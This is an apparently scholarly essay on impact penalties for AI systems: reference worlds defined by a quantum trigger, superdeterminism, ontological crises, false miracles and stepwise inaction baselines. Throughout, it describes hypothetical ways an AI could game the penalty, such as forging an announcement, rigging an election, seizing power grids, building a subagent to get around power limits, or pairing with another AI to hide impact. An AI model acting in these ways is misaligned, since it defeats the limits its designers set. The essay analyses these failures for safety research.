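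Hossenfelder and Palmer (2019) defend superdeterminism in *Rethinking Superdeterminism*, but one of their replies to critics raises a problem for using a trigger. Experimenters have used light from distant quasars to choose the settings in a Bell test, reasoning that nothing nearby could have influenced it. Hossenfelder and Palmer reply that if a photon from the quasar had had a slightly different wavelength, the past might have had to differ elsewhere too, and the experimenters might then have decided not to use the quasar's light. Similarly, in a world where the signal was blocked, the laboratory might have chosen another trigger or never built the AI. They add that some superdeterministic models contain no alternative worlds, so those models would have no reference world either.

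Most of the criticism concerns what else we would have to give up along with independence. Chen quotes Tim Maudlin's objection that a correlation between smoke and cancer in mice means nothing if the mice already disposed to get cancer always end up in the group that breathes the smoke. Hossenfelder and Palmer reply that the success of independence for mice doesn't show that it holds for electrons, since classical physics fails for electrons. Chen thinks this misses the point, because experimenters have to assume independence to learn anything, rather than finding it in one domain and extending it to another. He accepts that a theory could consistently violate independence for small systems and respect it for large ones, but he sees no worked-out mechanism that would confine the violations to small systems. A trigger is hard to fit into such a division, because it is designed to let a small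 quantum event decide something large.

Chen objects that a superdeterministic theory would probably be very complicated. Experimenters can choose settings by rolling dice or by using the digits of π or the letters in Act V of *Hamlet*, and the theory must produce the right unrepresentative sample every time. He would therefore give it a much lower prior probability than Bohmian mechanics, though not zero. A model by Ciepielewski, Okon and Sudarsky weakens this argument somewhat. In their model, every point of space contains its own internal copy of a universe, which follows Bohmian mechanics. All the copies start out identical, so the starting condition is simple to state, but Waegell and McQueen, citing Chen, say the model is excessive in what it claims exists.

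That model also suggests that superdeterminism may undermine a trigger less than the quasar example implies. If all the copies are identical, the visible world evolves as a single Bohmian universe would. With the same distribution over starting conditions, a blocked signal would then be accompanied by the same elections and hurricanes as in Bohmian mechanics. Depending on the theory, independence can fail between photons and polarizers without failing between a trigger and the stock market.

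### A seed that the AI works out, and a simulated world

Bell did not expect a serious theory to be superdeterministic. In a passage quoted by Waegell and McQueen, he wrote that he expected one to permit pseudorandomness, which would provide variables "sufficiently free for the purpose at hand". His example was a generator whose output depends on whether the millionth digit of its input is odd or even. That digit has a definite value, but it seems unlikely to be tied to anything else of interest. The same is true of the output of a pseudorandom trigger if nothing else shares its seed.

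The problem arises when the AI works out the seed. Suppose one seed in a million blocks the signal, and there is a one-in-a-billion chance that somebody has secretly rigged the generator to keep the AI off. While the AI doesn't know the seed, sabotage accounts for about 0.1% of the probability of a blocked signal. Then the AI deduces the seed and finds that it lets the signal through, with a one-in-a-million chance that this deduction is mistaken. Without sabotage, a blocked signal now requires both a mistake and an unlucky seed, a one-in-a-trillion combination. Sabotage therefore accounts for 99.9% of the remaining probability of a blocked signal. The reference world is now one where a determined group has penetrated the laboratory, and a low-impact AI has a reason to make its own world look like that.

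The AI could avoid this by treating the seed as a variable and keeping its earlier uncertainty about it. The seed's other uses must then stay unchanged, or the reference world will differ in those too.

A simulated world puts every trigger in this position. Imagine that the AI comes to believe that its universe is a computer program, and that one generator with one seed supplies all the apparent quantum randomness. How much this matters depends on the length of the seed. A 20-bit seed allows 1,048,576 possible histories, so a one-in-a-million trigger would block the signal in about one of them. The reference world would be that single history, in which Alice either wins the election or loses it, while her probability across the other million histories is about 0.5. R would be about 0.5 before the AI did anything. With a 32-bit seed there would be about 4,300 blocked histories, and the gap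 in Alice's chances would typically be below 0.01. With a 64-bit seed it would be negligible. (An AI unable to run the simulation for itself would go on estimating 0.5 for both worlds even with the short seed, since it could not tell which history was the blocked one.)

Whoever runs the program might also interfere. One of Waegell and McQueen's categories covers theories in which certain combinations of settings and hidden variables are physically impossible, and they illustrate it with goblins that tamper with experimenters' brains or random number generators. They remark that if we live in a simulation, its operators might tamper in the same way to stop us from discovering the code. Suppose the AI thinks there is one chance in a million that such operators exist and would block the activation of any powerful AI. Even this small a chance matters because the gas also blocks only one signal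 in a million, so given ¬X the AI would think it about as likely as not that the operators exist.

### Two theories and one blocked signal

The operators are an instance of the second objection to the mirror, that conditioning on the trigger shifts belief between accounts of how the trigger works. The following worked example is original to this discussion, with invented numbers. The AI has a credence of 0.999 in theory A, on which the trigger blocks one signal in a million, and a credence of 0.001 in theory B, on which it blocks one in a thousand. Then

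P(¬X) = 0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001999

P(B|¬X) = 0.000001 / 0.000001999 ≈ 0.50

P(B|X) ≈ 0.001

Now suppose the list of variables includes whether a large experiment announces a new particle in the next ten years. The probability of an announcement is 0.9 if B is true and 0.1 if A is true, whether the AI is on or off. It follows that

P(announcement|¬X) ≈ 0.50 × 0.9 + 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.50

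P(announcement|X) ≈ 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.1 ≈ 0.10

The two worlds differ by about 0.4 before the AI has acted, so with μ = 10 the AI loses 4 points even if it does nothing. It can get them back by forging an announcement in about 44% of the cases where none would otherwise come. The arithmetic is the same as for the power surge, except that the designers can't shield the gas from the laws of physics as they could from a surge.

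The problem is worse when ¬X is rare, because the theories' probabilities for it can then differ by a larger factor. If theory A gives a signal a one-in-two chance of being blocked, no rival can give it more than twice that chance, so a blocked signal can at most double the odds of B against A. If A gives it a one-in-a-million chance, a rival can give it up to a million times that chance, so a blocked signal can multiply the odds by up to a million.

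Not every change of theory has this effect. Bohmian mechanics, many-worlds, and any superdeterministic theory that exactly reproduces quantum predictions all give ¬X the same probability as the standard theory does, so conditioning on ¬X doesn't change the AI's credence in any of them. If its credence in superdeterminism is 0.01, then even if the "off" histories were completely unrepresentative on that theory, the gap would be at most 0.01 and the penalty at most 0.1. However, Hossenfelder and Palmer want a theory that makes predictions beyond quantum mechanics, and such a theory could behave like B.

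### Two repairs and a test

The designers could use a less lopsided trigger. The table keeps the credence in B at 0.001 and takes the worst case, in which B always blocks the signal.

| Signals blocked under A | Credence in B given ¬X | Gap in the announcement's probability | Penalty (μ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.002 | 0.0016 | 0.016 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
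| 1 in 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 0.80 | 8 |

A single half-silvered mirror belongs in the first row, so the shift between theories is a much smaller problem for it than for the original gas. But half the time, the designers end up with a machine that doesn't start. The repair also works only against theories the AI considers unlikely. If the AI's credence in B is 0.2, the gap is about 0.27 even for the mirror, and the penalty is 2.7.

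Testing helps with those theories. Suppose the designers send 10,000 signals through the original trigger with no AI attached, and none is blocked. B predicted that about ten would be, so the AI's credence in B falls from 0.001 to less than one in ten million, and the gap in the announcement's probability falls from 0.4 to about 0.00004. Tests can't rule out a theory in which the real activation differs from the tests, such as the one in which operators step in only when an AI is about to start.

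The other repair is to compare the two worlds within each theory and only then average, using the credences that the AI had before it conditioned on anything. Writing T for a theory,

R = Σ P(T) × max |P(V|X, T) − P(V|¬X, T)|

where the sum runs over all the theories the AI takes into account. In the example, the announcement has a probability of 0.1 with and without the AI under A, and 0.9 with and without it under B. Both gaps are zero, so R is zero, however rare ¬X is. Setting the trigger by intervention would also leave the credences unshifted, since the true physics is a common cause of the trigger's behaviour and the announcement.

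The order of the two steps matters. Suppose the AI is evenly split between two theories, and a plan would raise Alice's chances by 0.2 under one and lower them by 0.2 under the other. If the AI averages first, the effects cancel and R is zero. If it compares first, R is 0.2 and the penalty is 2. Comparing first therefore stops the AI from avoiding the penalty by balancing large, opposite effects across theories.

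This version also handles the machine that destroys the Earth much better than the definition that built in current physics, which gave a penalty of zero. If the AI has a credence of 0.95 in the new theory that predicts the disaster, the gap within that theory is 1, R is at least 0.95, and the penalty is at least 9.5. But the protection is weak when the AI only suspects that the new theory is true. At a credence of 0.001 the penalty is 0.01, and an AI with a useful task for the machine would go ahead. The designers could instead base the penalty on the largest gap under any theory with a credence above some threshold, such as 0.0001, which raises the penalty to 10. They would have to choose the threshold carefully, because almost any plan is disastrous according to some theory, and an AI that had to avoid disaster under every theory would do nothing.

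The average and the threshold work only if every theory gives ¬X a positive probability. A superdeterministic model without alternative worlds doesn't, and neither does a theory that includes the seed the AI has worked out. Both also assume that the AI can find X in each theory, which becomes harder as the theories get stranger.

### Messages from a gas, and people who doubt their models

Two of Armstrong's own designs ran into the same kind of shift, the first being the output wire in *Reduced impact AI*. Daniel Dewey pointed out that a coherent message under ¬X suggests that something else turned the AI on. A gas typing at random has a probability of about 10⁻²⁴ of producing a given 10-byte set of coordinates. If there is even a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that a cosmic ray started the AI after the signal failed and the AI then typed the right coordinates, the cosmic ray is more than a million times as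 likely to be the explanation. Given the message, the AI was almost certainly on, even though ¬X was meant to describe a world in which it never was.

Armstrong stipulates that the gas produced the message, so the AI doesn't have to infer the mechanism. But a comment under the post points out that a sufficiently powerful agent could predict and control a chaotic gas. The commenter calculates the probability of a 100-byte message as about one in 10²⁴¹, so the AI might prefer to believe that aliens had manipulated the gas, or that it was living in a simulation. If it concluded that only its immediate surroundings were being simulated, it might see no harm in a plan that would destroy everything else.

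The commenter considered requiring that the noise have no "systematic reason" behind it, but didn't know how to formalize that. The commenter also proposed very short outputs, with an n-bit answer split into n questions that each have a one-bit answer. A gas produces the right bit half the time, so a single correct bit needs no exotic explanation. This works only if the AI judges each bit separately, because the whole sequence is as improbable as before. Intervention seems cleaner here too, because an AI that sets the message directly in its model of the reference world has no reason to look for a sender.

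In the other design, people draw the inference. Armstrong and Levinstein mention in a footnote that if ¬X happened, humans would probably question their probability estimates, and they point to a method for dealing with this, which *Humans get different counterfactuals* describes. The worry is that people who see a one-in-a-million failure will decide that all their models are wrong and behave strangely, or will turn the AI on anyway. Either reaction would make the reference world a poor guide to normal life.

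The remedy is to send the signal through two stages. The first, Y, lets it through 99% of the time. The second, X, lets it through with probability 1 − ε, where ε is tiny. People can't tell which stage stopped the signal, so if the AI fails to start they conclude that it was almost certainly the first:

P(¬Y|¬Y or ¬X) ≈ 1 − 100ε

With ε at one in a million, that is 0.9999. A failure with a one-in-a-hundred chance gives people no reason to abandon their physics, and it is likely enough for them to plan for it. They will do so, perhaps by committing in advance not to try again. The AI still defines its reference world by ¬X, but the people in that world behave as if ¬Y had happened.

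The arrangement affects only the humans' beliefs. The AI knows that only the rare stage counts, so conditioning on ¬X still shifts its credence from theory A to theory B. With the same hardware, the reference world could instead be defined as the one where either stage stopped the signal. If A and B agree about the first stage and disagree about the second as before, the credence in B then rises only from 0.001 to about 0.0011, and the gap in the announcement's probability falls from 0.4 to about 0.00008. The designers already accept a 1% chance that the AI won't start, so this definition has no added downside for them, and under it the rare second stage serves little purpose.

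## Keeping the definition fixed when the world-model changes

The AI can compare the two worlds within a theory only if it can identify X in that theory. The designers defined X in terms of a wire, a gas and a signal, and the AI's next theory may not contain any of them.

### Goals written in terms of atoms

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. Its example is an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In the agent's model, temperature depends on how atoms move. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all. The agent can still predict what its actions will do, but it has no rule for deciding which results are better.

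An impact penalty can fail in the same way while the AI keeps working. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a penalty that adds up how far each atom ends up from where it would have been if the AI had done nothing. Once the AI learns that there are no atoms, only quarks, the sum has no terms and the penalty is zero. In the election example, the plan that rigs the vote would then score 1 instead of −4.

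In the opposite failure, an AI with a quantum model might treat any two actions as maximally different because they send the wavefunction into separate regions of the space of possible configurations. Every plan would then have the same penalty, so the penalty would no longer affect the AI's choice. Arbital warns that such an AI could be safe in training, while its model was crude, and unsafe afterwards.

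Armstrong and Levinstein's list of variables is more likely to survive a change of world-model than a list of atoms. People can measure air pressure in Dhaka whatever air turns out to be made of, and a new theory that couldn't account for barometer readings would be a bad one. The trigger is less likely to survive, because it acts once, in one place, and its definition may depend on *why* the signal stopped, which is the kind of detail that new theories revise.

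Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, because designers care about the outside world and the agent might manipulate its inputs. The approach would work even less well for the reference world, where the AI stays off and has no inputs.

### De Blanc's mapping between models

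De Blanc proposes translating the goal instead. His models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent chooses an action, the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation with probabilities that depend on the new state. T₀ is the old model's table of transition probabilities for a given action, and A₀ is its table of observation probabilities. T₁ and A₁ are the corresponding tables for the new model.

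He then looks for a mapping φ from each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and a mapping φ⁻¹ from each old state to a distribution over new ones. Despite the notation, φ⁻¹ need not be an exact inverse of φ. If the original utility function is U, the translated one is U∘φ, so the value of a new state is the average value of the old states it might correspond to.

With a good pair of mappings, either model can replace the other. We can translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back. This should agree with the new model's direct prediction, so φ⁻¹T₀φ should be close to T₁ for every action. The same should hold in the other direction, and A₀φ should be close to A₁, so that both models predict the same observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard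 measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. A search program starts from random mappings and repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the total divergence.

He tested this on an agent that believes its corridor has four positions. It can move left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five positions. In the best of ten runs, φ matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle position almost evenly between the old second and third. U∘φ was 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, which seems right.

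The ends were easy because the agent can see them. If its goal had been to stand on the third of the four positions, the same φ would assign 1 to the fourth of the five positions and 0.496 to the middle one. It's harder to say whether the designers would have wanted that. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it applies only to a certain class of models and isn't tractable for large ones.

### Three policies for the moment of change

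Suppose the AI replaces its world-model some time after activation. The designers could have given it any of these policies for the reference world:

- **Keep.** Store the probabilities P(V|¬X) from the old model and go on using those numbers.
- **Recompute.** Read the original definition of X again in the new model, and condition on it using the AI's current beliefs.
- **Translate.** Use mappings like de Blanc's. φ⁻¹ turns the old description of the world just before activation into a spread of states in the new model, the new laws run those states forward, and φ sorts the results into X and ¬X.

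When an AI's world-model changes, neither keeping its old goals nor re-evaluating them is obviously safer. The LessWrong wiki entry *Ontological crisis* warns that an AI that keeps its old goals could in the worst case pose an existential risk, and that one that re-evaluates them could become very unfriendly.

If the AI comes to believe in determinism and has learned enough about the gas to work out what it did, recomputing gives ¬X a probability of zero and leaves the reference world undefined. Keeping the stored numbers avoids this. Translating the old description into the new world-model also works, because a gas at a given temperature and pressure corresponds to a vast number of exact arrangements of molecules, and about one in a million of them blocks the signal. The old description also leaves the exact state of the atmosphere open, so next year's hurricane keeps a probability of about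 0.1 in both worlds. But both methods leave out what the AI has learned since activation, so it could again tip the election with apricots and incur almost no penalty, unless the designers add that knowledge to the old description.

Moving to many-worlds does not affect the stored numbers, since branch weights give the same probabilities as a single random outcome. Recomputing is risky, because the AI might take "turned on" to mean "turned on in some branch". Translation gives some protection against that mistake. Suppose the new model treats the whole quantum state as one hidden state, which contains both results of an evenly balanced photon measurement. In de Blanc's models the observation depends only on the hidden state, so this model predicts that two readings of the detector's log will disagree half the time, when in fact they agree. A model whose states are single branches predicts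 the agreement and would fit the old model much better. However, the method takes each model's observation probabilities as given, so the AI must already have decided to use branch weights.

The third change is a new theory of where the trigger's randomness comes from. Recomputing shifts the AI's credence between theories, which produced the 0.4 gap in the particle announcement. The AI can avoid this by translating X into each theory separately and comparing the two worlds within each theory. This method fails if nothing in a theory corresponds to ¬X, as in a superdeterministic model without alternative worlds. Translation also can't make the trigger independent if the new theory links it to other events.

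Keeping the old numbers is worst here, because a new theory usually changes other forecasts as well. Suppose the old model gave a probability of 0.01 to a solar storm that damages power grids next year, and the new one gives 0.6, whether the AI is on or off. R is then 0.59 if the AI does nothing, and with μ = 10 the penalty is 5.9. The AI could reduce the penalty by taking control of the world's grids to protect them. If the new model had instead lowered the probability from 0.6 to 0.01, the AI would have a reason to damage the grids. Storing the old P(V|X) as well would remove this penalty, but then no penalty would apply to anything that only the new theory predicts, including the machine that destroys the Earth.

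| Policy | Move to determinism | Move to many-worlds | New source of randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Works, but ignores later knowledge | Works, but ignores later knowledge | Penalizes the AI for the difference between two theories' forecasts |
| Recompute | Undefined if the AI can work out what the gas did | Undefined or always zero if "on" means "on in some branch" | Shifts credence between theories |
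| Translate | Works, but ignores later knowledge unless the designers add it | The same, provided the AI uses branch weights | Works within each theory that has a counterpart of ¬X |

Translation does best, but it needs a much more accurate mapping here than in the corridor. Suppose φ correctly sorts every blocked signal into ¬X, but also gives each world in which the signal got through a one in 10,000 probability of counting as blocked. With a one-in-a-million trigger, the wrongly sorted worlds outweigh the correctly sorted ones in ¬X by a hundred to one, so the reference world has about a 99% chance of containing a running AI. If the AI rigs the election, Alice's probability of winning is 1 in the real world and about 0.995 in this reference world. The penalty falls from 5 to 0.05, and the plan scores 0.95. Errors of this size are easy to make. Even in the corridor, de Blanc's φ⁻¹ matched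 the second of the four positions with the far left end of the longer corridor with probability 0.014.

A more balanced trigger would help with this too. If the signal fails half the time, a sorting error of one in 10,000 hardly changes the reference world. The designers could also require φ to put each state wholly in X or wholly in ¬X, and check φ against the recorded results of test signals.

All of this assumes that the AI's model changes at a definite moment. An AI that revises its model a little every day may have no such moment, and according to LessWrong, a change of ontology could go undetected until something goes wrong. De Blanc suggests that programmers might specify a family of models and translate the utility function into all of them before turning the agent on. Nobody would then have to notice the change, as long as the model the AI ends up with belongs to that family.

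### Closest worlds and closest models

Armstrong's *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* takes a different approach, starting from an imagined trial. RM is accused of killing Tybalt C. A journalist who is testifying blurts out that RM was in a street brawl with the Capulet gang. The judge replies that the conviction for the brawl is spent, and tells the jury to act as if RM had not been in it.

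Suppose a juror sets "RM was in the brawl" to false and keeps everything heard in court. The juror now needs another explanation for why the journalist mentioned a brawl and why the judge reacted. A conspiracy against RM would explain both, and since a conspiracy to frame him is more plausible if he is innocent, the juror acquits him. Conditioning on the statement being false leads to the same result, but also changes the juror's beliefs about what could have led RM to join the brawl. If RM has a gang tattoo, and everyone in the gang took part in the brawl, the juror must conclude that he isn't in the gang, and may have to explain the tattoo by imagining a mad tattooist who works on people in their sleep.

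An AI that supposes ¬X but keeps the observation that it is running makes the juror's mistake. It has to conclude that someone started it by hand, so its reference world contains a running AI.

Armstrong's "closest world" counterfactual drops the awkward observations too. The juror imagines a trial in which nobody mentioned the brawl and RM has no tattoo. This world doesn't have to be possible, so a deterministic AI could use it even if it were certain of X. But the AI needs a measure of distance between worlds, which the post doesn't supply. Lewis's ranking is one candidate, and the list of large-scale variables might provide another. Either measure should compare worlds only up to the moment of activation. Otherwise, the closest world will again be one in which something else starts the AI.

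Sometimes a person has made too many observations that contradict the supposition. A juror who is an old friend of RM, watched him plan the brawl over several days and saw it happen would have to deny much of their own experience to accept it. Similarly, most people can easily suppose that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago, but a palaeontologist cannot, because so much of what they know points to 66 million. For these cases Armstrong suggests a "closest model" counterfactual, which uses a non-expert's model that is otherwise as close as possible to one's own.

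An AI that has worked out the motion of every molecule in its gas is an expert of this kind. It could suppose ¬X by using the model of someone who knows only that the gas blocks one signal in a million. But if it also ignored everything else that person doesn't know, it would again overlook the machine that destroys the Earth. Armstrong says the right model depends on the purpose of the supposition. Here the purpose is to find out what the AI causes, so the AI should set aside what it knows about the trigger but still use what it knows about consequences.

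One commenter suggested that an AI juror could pass a list of permitted observations to a sub-agent, which would give the verdict. For the trigger, this would mean using a separate forecaster that never receives detailed data about the gas. Another commenter thought that most of the difficulty was in getting a program to find the common-sense model. That seems right, and it is much the same problem as finding X in a new theory.

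### Caring only about worlds with a miracle

Armstrong's idea of a false thermodynamic miracle changes what an AI cares about without changing its beliefs. It is meant to make one AI act as if a second AI will stay off, although the first AI knows that the second will almost certainly start. The second AI starts only if it receives a particular 100-bit code, which the designers send through a noisy gas. The miracle is a coincidence, with tiny probability ε, in which the gas molecules erase the signal and write 100 random bits in its place. The first AI's utility is the same constant in every world without a miracle, so nothing it does in those worlds affects its utility.

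Among the worlds the first AI cares about, the random bits match the code with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If ε is one in a million, the worlds where the miracle keeps the second AI off have a probability of ε(1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰), or about 10⁻⁶. The worlds where the miracle starts the second AI have a probability of ε·2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³⁷. The first AI therefore plans for the second to stay off.

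In reality the code almost certainly gets through. Once the second AI has started, the only remaining worlds the first AI cares about are those in which the gas replaced the code with an identical one. The first AI therefore drops its plan and acts as if that replacement had happened. It knew beforehand that it would probably have to do this, but it cares about almost none of the worlds in which it does so.

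A designer might use this to get a reference world by rewarding a forecasting AI for accuracy only in worlds where a miracle occurs. The forecasting AI would then predict how the election would go with the second AI off, without having to believe anything false.

The definition of a miracle depends heavily on physics. The AI has to distinguish a code that got through from an identical one that the gas produced by chance. In a deterministic gas, both codes follow from the input and the positions of the molecules. The natural test is whether the output would have been the same if the designers had sent something else. But that test is itself a counterfactual, and the miracle was supposed to supply the counterfactual. Also, if the AI learns the positions of the molecules, it will know that there was no miracle. It will then rate every forecast as equally good, so it can output anything.

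On many-worlds, a miracle happens in some branch, so the AI cares about a real but extremely faint part of reality. After the second AI has started, that part has a weight of about 8 × 10⁻³⁷. This is a million times less than the weight of a particular series of 100 coin tosses, but an AI that ignored such faint branches would have nothing left to care about. A new account of the randomness is also a threat, because the figure of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ assumes that the replacement bits are random. If there were even a 10⁻²⁰ chance that someone had erased an erased signal and then sent the correct code, this would be about ten billion times more likely than luck to explain a rewritten code. Armstrong accepts that the design may need a specific definition of a miracle, and assumes that the AI can't cause one.

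The design has another drawback that has little to do with physics. One reader objected that such an AI would sacrifice anything in the worlds without a miracle for a gain in the worlds with one. People almost certainly live in a world without a miracle.

Armstrong also described a version that needs no gas. A powerful program calculates the probability the AI assigns to each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible codes, then sends the least probable one, or the first in order if there is a tie. Raising the AI's estimate for any code makes that code less likely to be sent, so the AI apparently has to rate them all equally. The codes then tie and the program sends 100 zeros, which the designers can predict but the AI can't. This version depends on limits to the AI's computation, not on molecules or branches. Armstrong thought the physical version was more secure, because it seemed easier to define an event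 at a given place and time than to be sure the AI wouldn't evade those limits.

### Doing nothing as the reference

A simpler option is to compare what happens when the AI acts with what would happen if it did nothing. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the AI a "noop" action that has the same effect as being off for one time step. They contrast this with Armstrong and Levinstein's method, which conditions on an event in which nobody turned the AI on. In their own method, the AI's score at each step is its task reward minus β times the deviation of the real state from a baseline state.

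Krakovna and colleagues worked with a simple learning program in small grid worlds designed to expose bad incentives. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the agent takes the dish off the belt, because that state can't be reached once the person has eaten the sushi. A baseline where the agent does nothing from the beginning avoids this, since the person eats the sushi in that case too.

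That baseline fails in another grid world, where the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt. The vase would fall and break if the agent did nothing, so the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. A reference world in which nobody ever turned the AI on creates the same incentive. Arbital's example is an AI that cures cancer and then acts to keep the Earth's annual death statistics where they were.

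Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed the stepwise inaction baseline as the remedy. The AI compares its next action with doing nothing *now*, after everything it has already done. It is penalized once for each change and gains nothing by reversing it. To catch delayed effects, such as putting a vase on a belt that will drop it two steps later, the AI predicts how both options would play out if it took no further action.

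Turner and colleagues also measure impact in a different way, by how much an action changes the AI's ability to achieve a set of other goals. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, give the formula as

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ |Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the most that the AI could achieve on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is doing nothing. Suppose that doing nothing leaves it able to score 10 on one goal and 5 on another, and that breaking a vase would reduce the 5 to 3. The penalty is then 2/15, or about 0.13.

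### Which physical assumptions this drops

The stepwise baseline needs no trigger, so the AI never conditions on a rare event, and power surges and rival theories of the gas can't affect the reference world that way. Naiff and Goel describe the change as a move from counterfactual reasoning about the past to causal reasoning about the future. Any AI that plans has to predict the results of actions it won't take. Determinism raises a puzzle about these predictions too, since the AI will in fact take only one of the actions it considers, but the puzzle would affect all of its planning, not just the penalty.

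Doing nothing is also much easier to find in a new world-model than X is. De Blanc treats the agent's set of actions as a property of its body, so he holds that set fixed when the agent's model changes. If "do nothing" is an empty output, the AI can identify it without a mapping, whether the new model contains quarks, branches or hidden variables. The other goals in the penalty need translating, because designers may have written them in terms of the old model's states.

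Perfect prediction remains a problem. If the AI can foresee that its next action will lead to a hurricane and that doing nothing would not, the comparison includes the hurricane, as it did with the trigger.

### What it costs

This works only if doing nothing is safe. Naiff and Goel give the example of a self-driving car on a bend, where doing nothing causes a crash. The car would be penalized for steering.

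A stepwise baseline also treats past accidents as normal. If an AI starts a fire by mistake, the fire is part of the baseline one step later. Doing nothing then means letting the building burn down, so putting out the fire counts as a large impact. If the baseline were the world where the AI was never turned on, putting out the fire would reduce the penalty. Naiff and Goel similarly think that offsetting is sometimes desirable. For example, a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries ought to close it afterwards.

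Two AIs can also hide each other's impact. In a case that Arbital credits to Armstrong, both have the same task, and if either does nothing, the other does all of it. Each AI then finds that its own work makes almost no difference, although together they may change the world greatly. A trigger wouldn't solve this if the second AI had its own switch.

The attainable-utility penalty is also limited because, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes, it protects only the agent's own options. Something can matter a great deal to people but have little effect on the AI's ability to pursue its other goals. Naiff and Goel also report that an AI can get around a limit on its own power by building a subagent, because the penalty counts only what the AI itself could achieve.

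### Where the method stands

Researchers still use the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts it because it avoids penalizing one action several times and makes the penalty for inaction zero. Its penalty applies only to changes for the worse. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) extend the comparison with a "defer or no-op" action to language-model agents, using scores from a group of overseers.

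Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes an attainable-utility penalty one of five separate objectives for an AI that accepts correction and shutdown. He replaces the real "do nothing" action with a symbolic one that leaves the state of the world unchanged. The AI can never choose this action and uses it only for comparison. The penalty therefore no longer requires the AI to have a safe way of doing nothing, which would help in the case of the car on the bend. But a frozen state is a poor reference if other things in the world are moving, and the person waiting for the sushi would count as a disturbance.

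Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, return to the world without the AI but don't use a trigger to define it. Their model has a table of transition probabilities for each action and one more for the case in which nobody deploys the agent. The "baseline value" is the value of the world that this extra table produces. The "orthogonal value" is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. They call an outcome catastrophic to the degree that its value falls from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value. In their grid-world example, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good state that people have already created and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. The orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has destroyed half of the difference.

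Marklund and colleagues use this to judge an agent from outside, with probabilities that express the designer's uncertainty. The baseline therefore doesn't change when the AI revises its own model of physics. For an impact penalty, the AI would have to estimate the extra table itself. Without a trigger, the table isn't tied to any physical event, so an AI with a new world-model would have to work out again what "nobody deployed the agent" means.
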